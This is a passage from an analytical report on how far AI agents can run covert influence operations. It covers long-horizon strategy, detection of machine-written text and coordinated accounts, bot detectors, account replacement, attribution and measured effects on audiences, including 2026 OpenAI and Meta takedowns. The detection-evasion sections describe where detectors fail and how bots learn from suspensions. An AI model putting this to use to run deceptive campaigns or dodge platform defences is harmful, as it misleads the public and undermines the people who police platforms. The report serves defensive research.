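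A 500-hour horizon may also be the wrong target. The people behind Doppelganger may have spent only a few days deciding to move to Hungary and left the rest to staff or software. If the connected, strategic part of a three-month campaign takes a person 25 hours, the best models already have a horizon that long on software tasks. But METR compares models with people new to the job who have little background knowledge. If good strategy draws on years of experience with a country's politics, 500 hours of work by a newcomer would not replace it. And a model with a 500-hour horizon would still fail half the tasks of that length.

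### Learning from an audience

Extrapolating from software tasks treats months-long strategy as a longer version of the same work. Whether that is right depends mostly on how quickly and clearly an agent can see the results of its actions. An agent fixing a bug can run tests within seconds, and one running a shop can see its balance fall. An agent trying to change people's beliefs may wait weeks for results, and the effect may be too small to detect.

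Eight weeks of covert chatbot arguments about basic income moved opinions by about 1 point on a 100-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an agent would need to survey about 7,200 people before the campaign and another 7,200 after it to distinguish a shift of that size from chance. The surveys still wouldn't show whether the campaign or the news had caused the shift. A drop in the number of people who see the campaign's posts is also hard to interpret, because the message may be dull, the platform may have restricted the accounts, or a rival may have answered well, and each calls for a different response.

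Poor feedback also makes it harder to train models for this work. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. An operator could train an agent on simulated audiences instead, but the agent would then learn what persuades models, which may not persuade people.

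*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how well AI companies' models perform in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If research inside an AI company is that much harder than a benchmark, running a covert campaign in a foreign country may be even harder.

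The opposite view is that agents are merely behind on such work. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Todd argues that answers vary in how hard they are to check, that the usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd allows that a few abilities, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

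METR's own tests of judgment partly support both sides. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that progress stops when work can't be checked automatically.

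Scarce feedback is probably a separate obstacle, but a smaller one than it first seems, because human strategists face it too. The Doppelganger operators kept running ads that almost nobody saw. An agent that did no better could still replace them, and better harnesses and another year or so of progress might well be enough for that. To learn over several months what changes a particular public's beliefs, an agent would need feedback that human operators also rarely get. Longer time horizons on software tasks give little reason to expect agents to learn this.

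An operator who only wants to change what people talk about can see results within hours by counting posts. Agents will therefore probably be able to run that kind of campaign unattended before they can run one meant to change beliefs.

In the meantime, people and agents will probably share the work. In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed operations to come first. People would contribute local knowledge, credibility, access to platforms and strategic judgment, while models would supply volume, translation and help with personas. Meta similarly thinks that "human, technical, and organizational bottlenecks" still limit full automation. Some of these limits have little to do with intelligence, since even a model that plans well needs someone to give it a budget and permission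 to spend it.

### Why the public record lags behind

A successful operation would try to stay hidden, so the absence of a public case isn't evidence that agents can't hold a strategy for months. Evidence that takes months to gather is always about older models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, so nobody could have watched it run a three-month campaign by early December. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models' horizons will be about three times as long at the end of a six-month trial as at the start.

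Researchers could study much of this without deceiving anyone. An agent could run an openly AI-made radio station or newsletter for six months on a fixed budget, with the goal of getting more people to use a public library. The researchers would introduce setbacks, such as a budget cut or a rival station, and record each time a person had to step in. Petersson describes turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' real businesses, including radio stations, into repeatable tests, which would let researchers put newer models through the same events. The six-month trial could show whether an agent keeps its goal, manages its money and notices when a plan has failed. It would not involve false identities or platforms trying to remove the agent's accounts.

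## Avoiding detection and surviving removal

An influence operation that runs for months has to outlast the people trying to shut it down. "Evading detection" can mean three different things:

- Readers can't tell that a machine wrote a text.
- A platform can't tell that a set of accounts is working together.
- Investigators can't tell who is behind the accounts.

Language models already pass for people in short conversations. This gives an operation limited protection, because a platform can remove a network of accounts without knowing whether a person or a model wrote its posts.

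### Whether people recognize a machine

People who aren't told they are talking to an AI usually can't identify it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-member online teams, many of which secretly included one or two AI agents. Afterward, participants labeled 32% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of their human ones, a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew more about AI did no better. Software could accurately distinguish AI from human teammates from the conversations, but participants relied on impressions such as speed and fluency, which were poor guides.

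People do little better when they are looking for a machine. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then choose the human. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it played a persona. Models also passed in 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

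*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of these chats. The human interrogators had judged 55% of the pairs correctly, and only 40% when the AI had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged 89% correctly, and personas made little difference to its accuracy. That accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify one chat at a time, which is closer to a platform's task. The chats came from older models, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

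Many people suspect that they are dealing with machines, but they are often wrong. In a British survey of 503 people for *RealityTest* (2026), 301 remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a person. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in discussions without any AI believed that one was present, about the same share as in discussions that had one. Accusations by users are therefore weak evidence that an account is fake, and a lack of them, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, does little to show that an operation can stay hidden.

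### Software that looks for machine-written text

Text detectors can work well on long documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the detectors GPTZero and Pangram raised very few false alarms on essays written before ChatGPT came out. The researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI, so they couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed.

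Short posts, the main output of many influence operations, are much harder to identify as machine-written. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a detector called Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of machine-written documents but only 32% when the text was 50 words long. RADAR seemed to improve on short texts, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of the short texts written by people. Binoculars performed about equally well at every length, so the choice of detector matters a lot.

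Detection is unreliable partly because developers set a detector's threshold on one kind of text and others use it on another. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on long passages can give a very different rate on short ones. It also cites a study of 13 detectors whose false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found more false alarms on real web pages than on the benchmark texts used to set the thresholds.

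Language models can also detect machine-written text, and newer models are better at it. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that the oldest generation of models missed more than 80% of machine-written texts, while the newest missed about 13% of those written by models of its own generation.

When people write most comments, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag more people than agents. Suppose agents write 10,000 of a million short comments, and a detector catches 32% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 3,200 comments by agents and 9,900 by people, so about three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A correct flag doesn't prove deception either, since many people openly or innocently use AI to translate or polish their writing.

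### Why fluent text does not hide coordination

As well as text, platforms examine accounts' behavior (what they do and when), technical indicators (such as the devices they use) and network links (which accounts promote one another or share administrators). In one fraud case, Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages after finding, among other signs, that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate number of accounts, a pattern that better writing would not have hidden.

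Behavior can reveal that accounts are connected even when their comments are worded differently. If two unconnected accounts each comment on 20 posts chosen at random from 10,000, they will have an average of 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 posts in common. If they share ten, chance is not a plausible explanation. The overlap might still have an innocent cause, such as both users supporting the same football team, so investigators look for several independent kinds of link before concluding that accounts are working together. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that AI coordination can be hard to distinguish from a genuine grassroots campaign, in which many people suddenly act at once.

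An operation can't easily give up coordination, because its accounts usually have to support the same message or make one another look popular. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most published methods for finding coordinated accounts rely on obvious overlaps, such as identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. A model that rewrites each message removes the copied text, but not necessarily the other overlaps. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, for example, the operators still mostly re-shared one another's posts.

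### Bot detectors and unfamiliar bots

Software that detects individual bot accounts often scores very well on standard datasets. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports accuracy of 98.5% and 97.5% on two datasets of bots that use language models. Such scores can fall sharply when a detector is tested on bots unlike those it was trained on.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a five-day test on a purpose-built social network. The network had 80 bots and 225 accounts for recruited participants, 86 of whom were active. The bots promoted positions on four topics, including a wealth tax and genetically modified food. They used a program trained by trial and error, rather than a language model, to choose their actions.

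One detector, BotBuster, had been 82% to 97% accurate on older datasets but was only 43% to 56% accurate here. Calling every account a bot would have been 51% accurate in the same comparison. Participants did somewhat better when the researchers pooled their reports and gave more weight to reliable reporters. About 67% of the accounts flagged this way were bots, but they included only 51% of all the bots. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots.

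The detectors improved after retraining on examples of the new bots. BotBuster's accuracy rose to 61%, and the most accurate combination of retrained detectors and human reports reached 80%. A new kind of bot may therefore be hardest to detect before defenders have identified any examples. However, the test was small, and real platforms have technical information that these detectors lacked.

### Meta's assessment, and the networks it did not catch

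In August 2026, Meta concluded that behavioral detection approaches "remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It identified the networks in its report through behavior, technical indicators and network analysis, which it considers difficult to disguise completely, even with AI. But it warned that the next phase may depend less on content quality than on "operational scale and adaptation speed", and it expects defenders' current advantage to be temporary.

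Every network in the report used AI and was still detected, which is good evidence that using AI doesn't make a network undetectable. The report is much weaker evidence of how often detection succeeds, because a company that searches for behavioral signals will mostly find networks that produce them, and its report will omit the rest.

Suppose a platform removes 12 networks in six months, about as many as Meta's report describes individually. Because the total number of active networks is unknown, those 12 could be most of them or a small fraction.

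| Active networks (assumed) | Removed | Missed | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| 240 | 12 | 228 | 5% |

Trends in removals are also hard to interpret. If a platform removes twice as many networks in one six-month period as in the previous one, its detection may have improved, or there may be twice as many networks. Its detection rate could even have fallen if the number of networks more than doubled.

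The speed of detection also matters. Meta's systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, but about 184,200 accounts, some of them possibly fake, followed the Pages of a network based in France and Spain by the time Meta removed it. Both cases count as successful detections, but only the early blocking clearly prevented an operation from reaching an audience.

Comparing a platform's removals with the networks that independent researchers find can give a rough estimate of how many the platform misses. Suppose a platform has removed 12 networks, and researchers find eight, four of which the platform had already caught. If those eight are typical, the platform catches about half of all networks, so there were about 24 active ones. The true number is probably higher, because both the platform and the researchers are more likely to find careless operations.

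Meta found a Russian network that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", only after OpenAI shared information about it. One case isn't enough to estimate the detection rate, but it shows that Meta's own systems don't find every network first.

### Seeded tests, audits and data access

In a seeded test, researchers place a known amount of fake activity on a platform and count how much the platform removes. Because they know the total, they can calculate the share removed, at least for the kind of activity they plant.

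Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, ran such a test for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In late 2025, they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for nonpolitical posts they had created on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the orders and checked five weeks later which ones still existed. On average, platforms had removed 50% of them, up from 13% in the 2024 test. The average hides huge differences:

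| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
| --- | --- |
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

The researchers then reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of those. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers showed it, but not from the other posts in the test, so its weakness was evidently in finding the activity rather than removing it.

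The results for Facebook and Instagram are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Meta's claim that its detection works, but they don't show that Meta misses 61% of influence operations. The test used commercial accounts that sold popularity to anyone, not a network of agents with personas, and Meta may put more effort into finding political networks.

A more relevant test would compare small networks run by agents with similar ones run by people. The platform's management would agree in advance, but its detection staff wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the test. The accounts could discuss a harmless topic, such as local gardening, with volunteers who had consented. Researchers would record the share of networks the platform found and how many days it took to find them. If it found both kinds equally often and fast, Meta's assessment would have much stronger support.

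Independent auditors could estimate how many accounts in hidden networks a platform has missed by using its internal records to investigate a random sample of accounts it had not removed. Because such accounts may be rare, the sample would have to be large or focus on active political discussions. Schroeder and colleagues want public audits to accompany continuous monitoring by platforms. Outside researchers with access to the data could also apply their own methods to the same accounts and find networks that the platform's methods overlook.

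There is currently too little public reporting to assess how well AI agents avoid detection and survive removal. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that X published no enforcement update during their test, and that Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram.

### Who is behind a network

A platform may find every account in a network without learning who paid for it. Meta, for example, does not name the Israeli network's clients or whoever hired the freelancers linked to the French and Spanish network. Payments can also be hard to trace. In the NATO center's test, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could follow only four of the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments from start to finish.

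These difficulties come from hiring intermediaries, which doesn't require AI. AI could make them worse by removing clues. A model can avoid the mistakes typical of foreign writers, and an operation with fewer employees has fewer people who might later talk to reporters, as former staff of the Internet Research Agency did.

An operator who uses a company's model leaves a record of requests that can help the company identify the operator, as in the "Deadshot" case. Running an open-weight model privately leaves its developer no such record. No public study seems to have compared how often investigators identify the people behind agent-run and human-run networks, so the overall effect of AI on attribution is unknown.

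### Replacing accounts and learning from removals

An operation can survive removals just by replacing its accounts. Working out why the platform removed them is harder, but it can make the operation cheaper to sustain. Suppose an operation needs 100 working accounts and each lasts a week. If it doesn't learn how to make them last longer, it has to replace all 100 every week. If only one in ten purchased accounts works, as IntelEye found, that means buying 1,000 a week.

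| Who or what, and where | Replacing accounts | Learning from removals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in real operations | Shown | Partly shown |
| Agents in real operations | Not shown | Not shown |
| Models in Anthropic's simulation | Shown, at least in part | Not measured separately |
| Trained bots on a purpose-built platform | Shown | Shown in a limited form |

Human-run operations routinely replace lost accounts and infrastructure. Meta says Doppelganger constantly regenerates its infrastructure, and an Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan kept accounts in reserve. Meta also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created mainly in Pakistan and probably stockpiled for scams. Dormant accounts are hard to detect by behavior because they do almost nothing that a platform could analyze. Meta found these through other signs, including some present at registration.

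Evidence that people learn from removals is more mixed. The groups behind Doppelganger tried new methods after years of removals, but they also brought back the old ones that Meta had been blocking.

The bots in the five-day test are the clearest example of software that learned from removals. During training in a simulated network, the controlling program lost points whenever a detector suspended one of its accounts. In the live test, each campaign began with five active bots and had 15 in reserve. The training shows that software can learn to account for removal when the penalty is clear and it faces only one detector. A real platform uses many signals and usually doesn't explain which one led to a removal, so an agent there would have much less to learn from.

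Anthropic's test includes bans and rate limits, but its published scores don't show whether a model worked out why an account was banned or just continued with other accounts.

Defenders can also learn during a campaign. La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported. This raised one detector's combined score for precision and coverage by as much as 20%, but on some days the reports were too few or too unreliable, and retraining lowered the score.

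## Effects on real audiences

An operation can keep hundreds of accounts active for months without changing anyone's mind. For it to have an effect, people have to see its messages, pay attention to them, believe them and usually act on them. Its effect is the difference between what people think or do and what they would have thought or done without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only this kind of comparison, applied to behavior, can measure influence rigorously.

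### From a view to a changed mind

The steps multiply:

people who act = people who see the message × share who engage with it × share of those it persuades × share of those who act

Most persuasion experiments measure only the third term, because the researchers pay participants for their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also measured the second term. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.88%) made at least two statements in a conversation with the chatbot. In a separate survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. A month later, the increase was about 5 points.

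Suppose an operation shows the same ad to 100,000 people, and a quarter of those it persuades then act, for example by writing to a politician. The quarter is made up, but the other two rates come from Chen and colleagues.

| Step | Rate | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the ad | | 100,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% | 885 |
| Still persuaded a month later | 5% | 44 |
| Act on it | 25% | 11 |

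Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the ad's appeal would double the number of people won over, but the ad has much more room for improvement. More than 99% of the people who saw the ad never talked to the chatbot, so even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would win over only 885 people.

Far more people will read a post than talk to a chatbot, but the post will usually affect them less. The operation also has to get the post in front of them. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped operators with volume and translation but didn't solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

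### The cost of persuading one person

Chen and colleagues divided the cost of each contact by the share of people it would persuade for at least a month.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, Meta ads without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
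| Political video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that it would keep all of its effect outside a survey and that a video ad would keep 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video ad would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per person.

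Discounting the effects of the chatbot and the video equally may be unfair, because people who answer an ad for a chatbot have chosen to talk to it, while people often ignore a video. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, so some discount is appropriate. They acknowledge both problems. Their estimates are best read as showing how much the answer depends on behavior outside the laboratory.

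Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending was on recruiting people. Cheaper models would therefore hardly lower the cost per person persuaded. The newest models probably would lower it, by being more persuasive than the one in this experiment. An influence operation might also avoid the cost of recruitment by having fake accounts reply to strangers. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that flooding social media could be more cost-effective than a chatbot.

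Recruitment also limits scale. If all of the survey site's roughly 110,000 active American users took part, about 5,500 would be persuaded. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. The researchers call these "votes", although the experiment measured support for a policy, not how people voted.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can't run experiments on a live operation, so they usually measure how far its content has spread. The standard tool is a six-category scale that Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale* before working at OpenAI. The scale tracks content from the "insertion point", the community where the operators first plant it, to each "breakout", when other people carry it into a new community.

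| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017 and died out within hours |
| 2 | One platform with breakout, or several without | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several platforms, with several breakouts | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream media covered it |
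| 4 | Beyond social media into mainstream media | An Iranian false story about the World Cup in Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee, which led senior officials there to resign |

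Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who need to decide quickly which operations deserve attention. They rarely know what the operators wanted, and they can't separate an operation's effect on opinion from the effect of everything else in the news. Audience figures don't solve either problem. As many as 126 million American Facebook users may have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, but that number excludes Twitter and Instagram and doesn't show how often each person saw a post.

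A category describes an operation's potential impact at one moment, so an operation can move to a higher or lower category over time. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms, which put the operation in Category 6. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was hurt.

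Hostile attention also counts as reach. If a newspaper reports a claim to debunk it, the claim still reaches a new audience, although the readers may believe it less than before. This matters for the highest rating OpenAI has given.

### Two operations from October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". It rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above a 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026).

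The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for fake material. They worked through the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Under the name of an invented manager, Mia Clark, they hired, paid and directed local researchers. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

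The operation received its rating of 5 because of a hoax about schools. The operators say that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during World War II. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

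The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, which shows that officials took the rumor seriously but not how many people believed it. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are unreliable evidence of success.

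The Iranian operation relied more on ChatGPT. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles about the US-Iran conflict and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The articles appeared more often after the two countries went to war in 2026, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

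The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

Neither case shows an agent running an operation. OpenAI writes that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. That help may still have mattered. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

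### Where the reach seems to come from

The Iranian case allows an unusually close comparison between articles and comments, because the same people used the same model to write both about the same war. The articles reached further than the comments. An established outlet already has readers who trust it to some degree, while a new fake account does not. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and found that those that got into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

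If this is right, an agent would help an operation most by persuading someone who already has an audience, such as an editor, a school principal or a politician. One such success would be worth more than another hundred thousand comments. This kind of persuasion is also harder to automate, since people with an audience have reasons to check who is writing to them. The Iranian meme network that Meta removed proposed joint posts to politicians and news outlets, without success.

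But part of the pattern comes from how the scale defines its categories. Unless someone famous repeats it, content that stays on social media normally can't rise above Category 3 even if a million people read it, while an article that gets into the mainstream media counts as Category 4 even if almost nobody reads it. Johnson reports that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some placements also required no persuasion. At least one fake journalist posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review. To know whether the articles influenced more people than the comments did, we would need to know how many people read each and what they thought afterward.

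The contrasting case of the International Burke Institute, another Russian front, seems to support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed expert community in Israel whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and some carried the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the site. Those posts typically got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

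The two ratings don't show that an operation gains more from real researchers than from a facade of copied articles. Dark Clark got its 5 for the school hoax, not for the center's articles, which might have earned no better rating than the Burke Institute's. The operations also had different audiences and subjects, and perhaps very different budgets.

A handful of exposed operations would be weak evidence in any case, because OpenAI can only find operators who use its models. OpenAI also found the Russian operation's impact with the help of reports the operators had written with ChatGPT, which described their successes and gave investigators specific stories to look for. A group that planted the same stories without writing about them might have received a much lower rating or never been discovered. Linvill thinks that using AI as a shortcut helped get the Russians caught.

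### What measures of spread miss

The scale suits operations designed to attract attention. A 2026 workshop paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, proposes also measuring three things that need not involve wide exposure: individual conversations between people and AI, the integration of fake accounts into communities, and information inherent to the models. It starts from Anthropic's report on the service that ran 100 political personas, in which the company asked for ways to evaluate operations that build relationships rather than aim for viral posts.

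The clearest gap in the evidence is private conversation. The MEK-linked agent that impersonated an activist may have deeply affected a few dozen people, but researchers could not tell that from likes or shares. OpenAI had the same problem with an operation that used an X account called Focus Lens News. OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to assess the operation's covert social engineering (deceiving particular people into cooperating).

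Community integration can also influence people without spreading visibly. Suppose a persona spends a year in a neighborhood group of 300 people, answering questions about schools and buses and gradually making one political view seem normal there. Because none of its posts leave the group, the operation would stay in Category 1 even if it changed how half the members voted.

The third item matters because many people now get information from chatbots. If a propaganda site ends up in a chatbot's training data or search results, the chatbot could repeat the site's claims to people who never visit it, so the site's traffic would not be a reliable measure of its influence.

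These effects are much harder to observe than newspaper articles, so investigators count the articles. Chat logs are private, and outsiders can't tell which source led a model to a particular answer. Even if we knew that an agent had talked to 50 people for a month, we wouldn't know whether it had changed any of their opinions.

View and follower counts can also make an operation look more effective than it was. Another operation, which used an AI newsreader, got about 255,000 views on 50 YouTube videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, but the account had probably belonged to someone else first. Figures like these do not settle DiResta's question about public opinion.

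### Studies of exposure to past operations

The best evidence on the effects of a real operation comes from studies that match survey answers to what people encountered on social media. Eady and colleagues (2023) did this for about 1,500 Americans who used Twitter during the 2016 election campaign. A small minority of users, especially strong Republicans, accounted for most of the exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and users saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

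Bail and colleagues (2020) found a similar result among 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in late 2017. Interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behavior over one month. The users who interacted most with the accounts were already very interested in politics and mostly followed people who agreed with them, so their attitudes and behavior may have had little room to change.

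These findings are evidence against the assumption that a large operation must have had a large effect. They don't cover Facebook, Instagram or the leaked Democratic emails, and neither study could assign exposure at random. Both studies also examined posts that people wrote to meet a quota, before language models could hold a conversation with each reader.

Studies of this size also cannot rule out small effects. In the example above, the chatbot persuaded 44 out of 100,000 people, or 0.044%. To reliably detect a difference that small by comparing the opinions of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, researchers would need about 20 million people in each group. An effect too small for these studies to detect could still decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, a margin of 0.009%.

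The same obstacles apply to the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers can't tell from spending totals, view counts or lists of removed accounts whether an AI-run operation changed any votes. They would need a panel of voters whose feeds they had recorded before election day, and platforms would have to identify the accounts involved so researchers could work out who had seen them.
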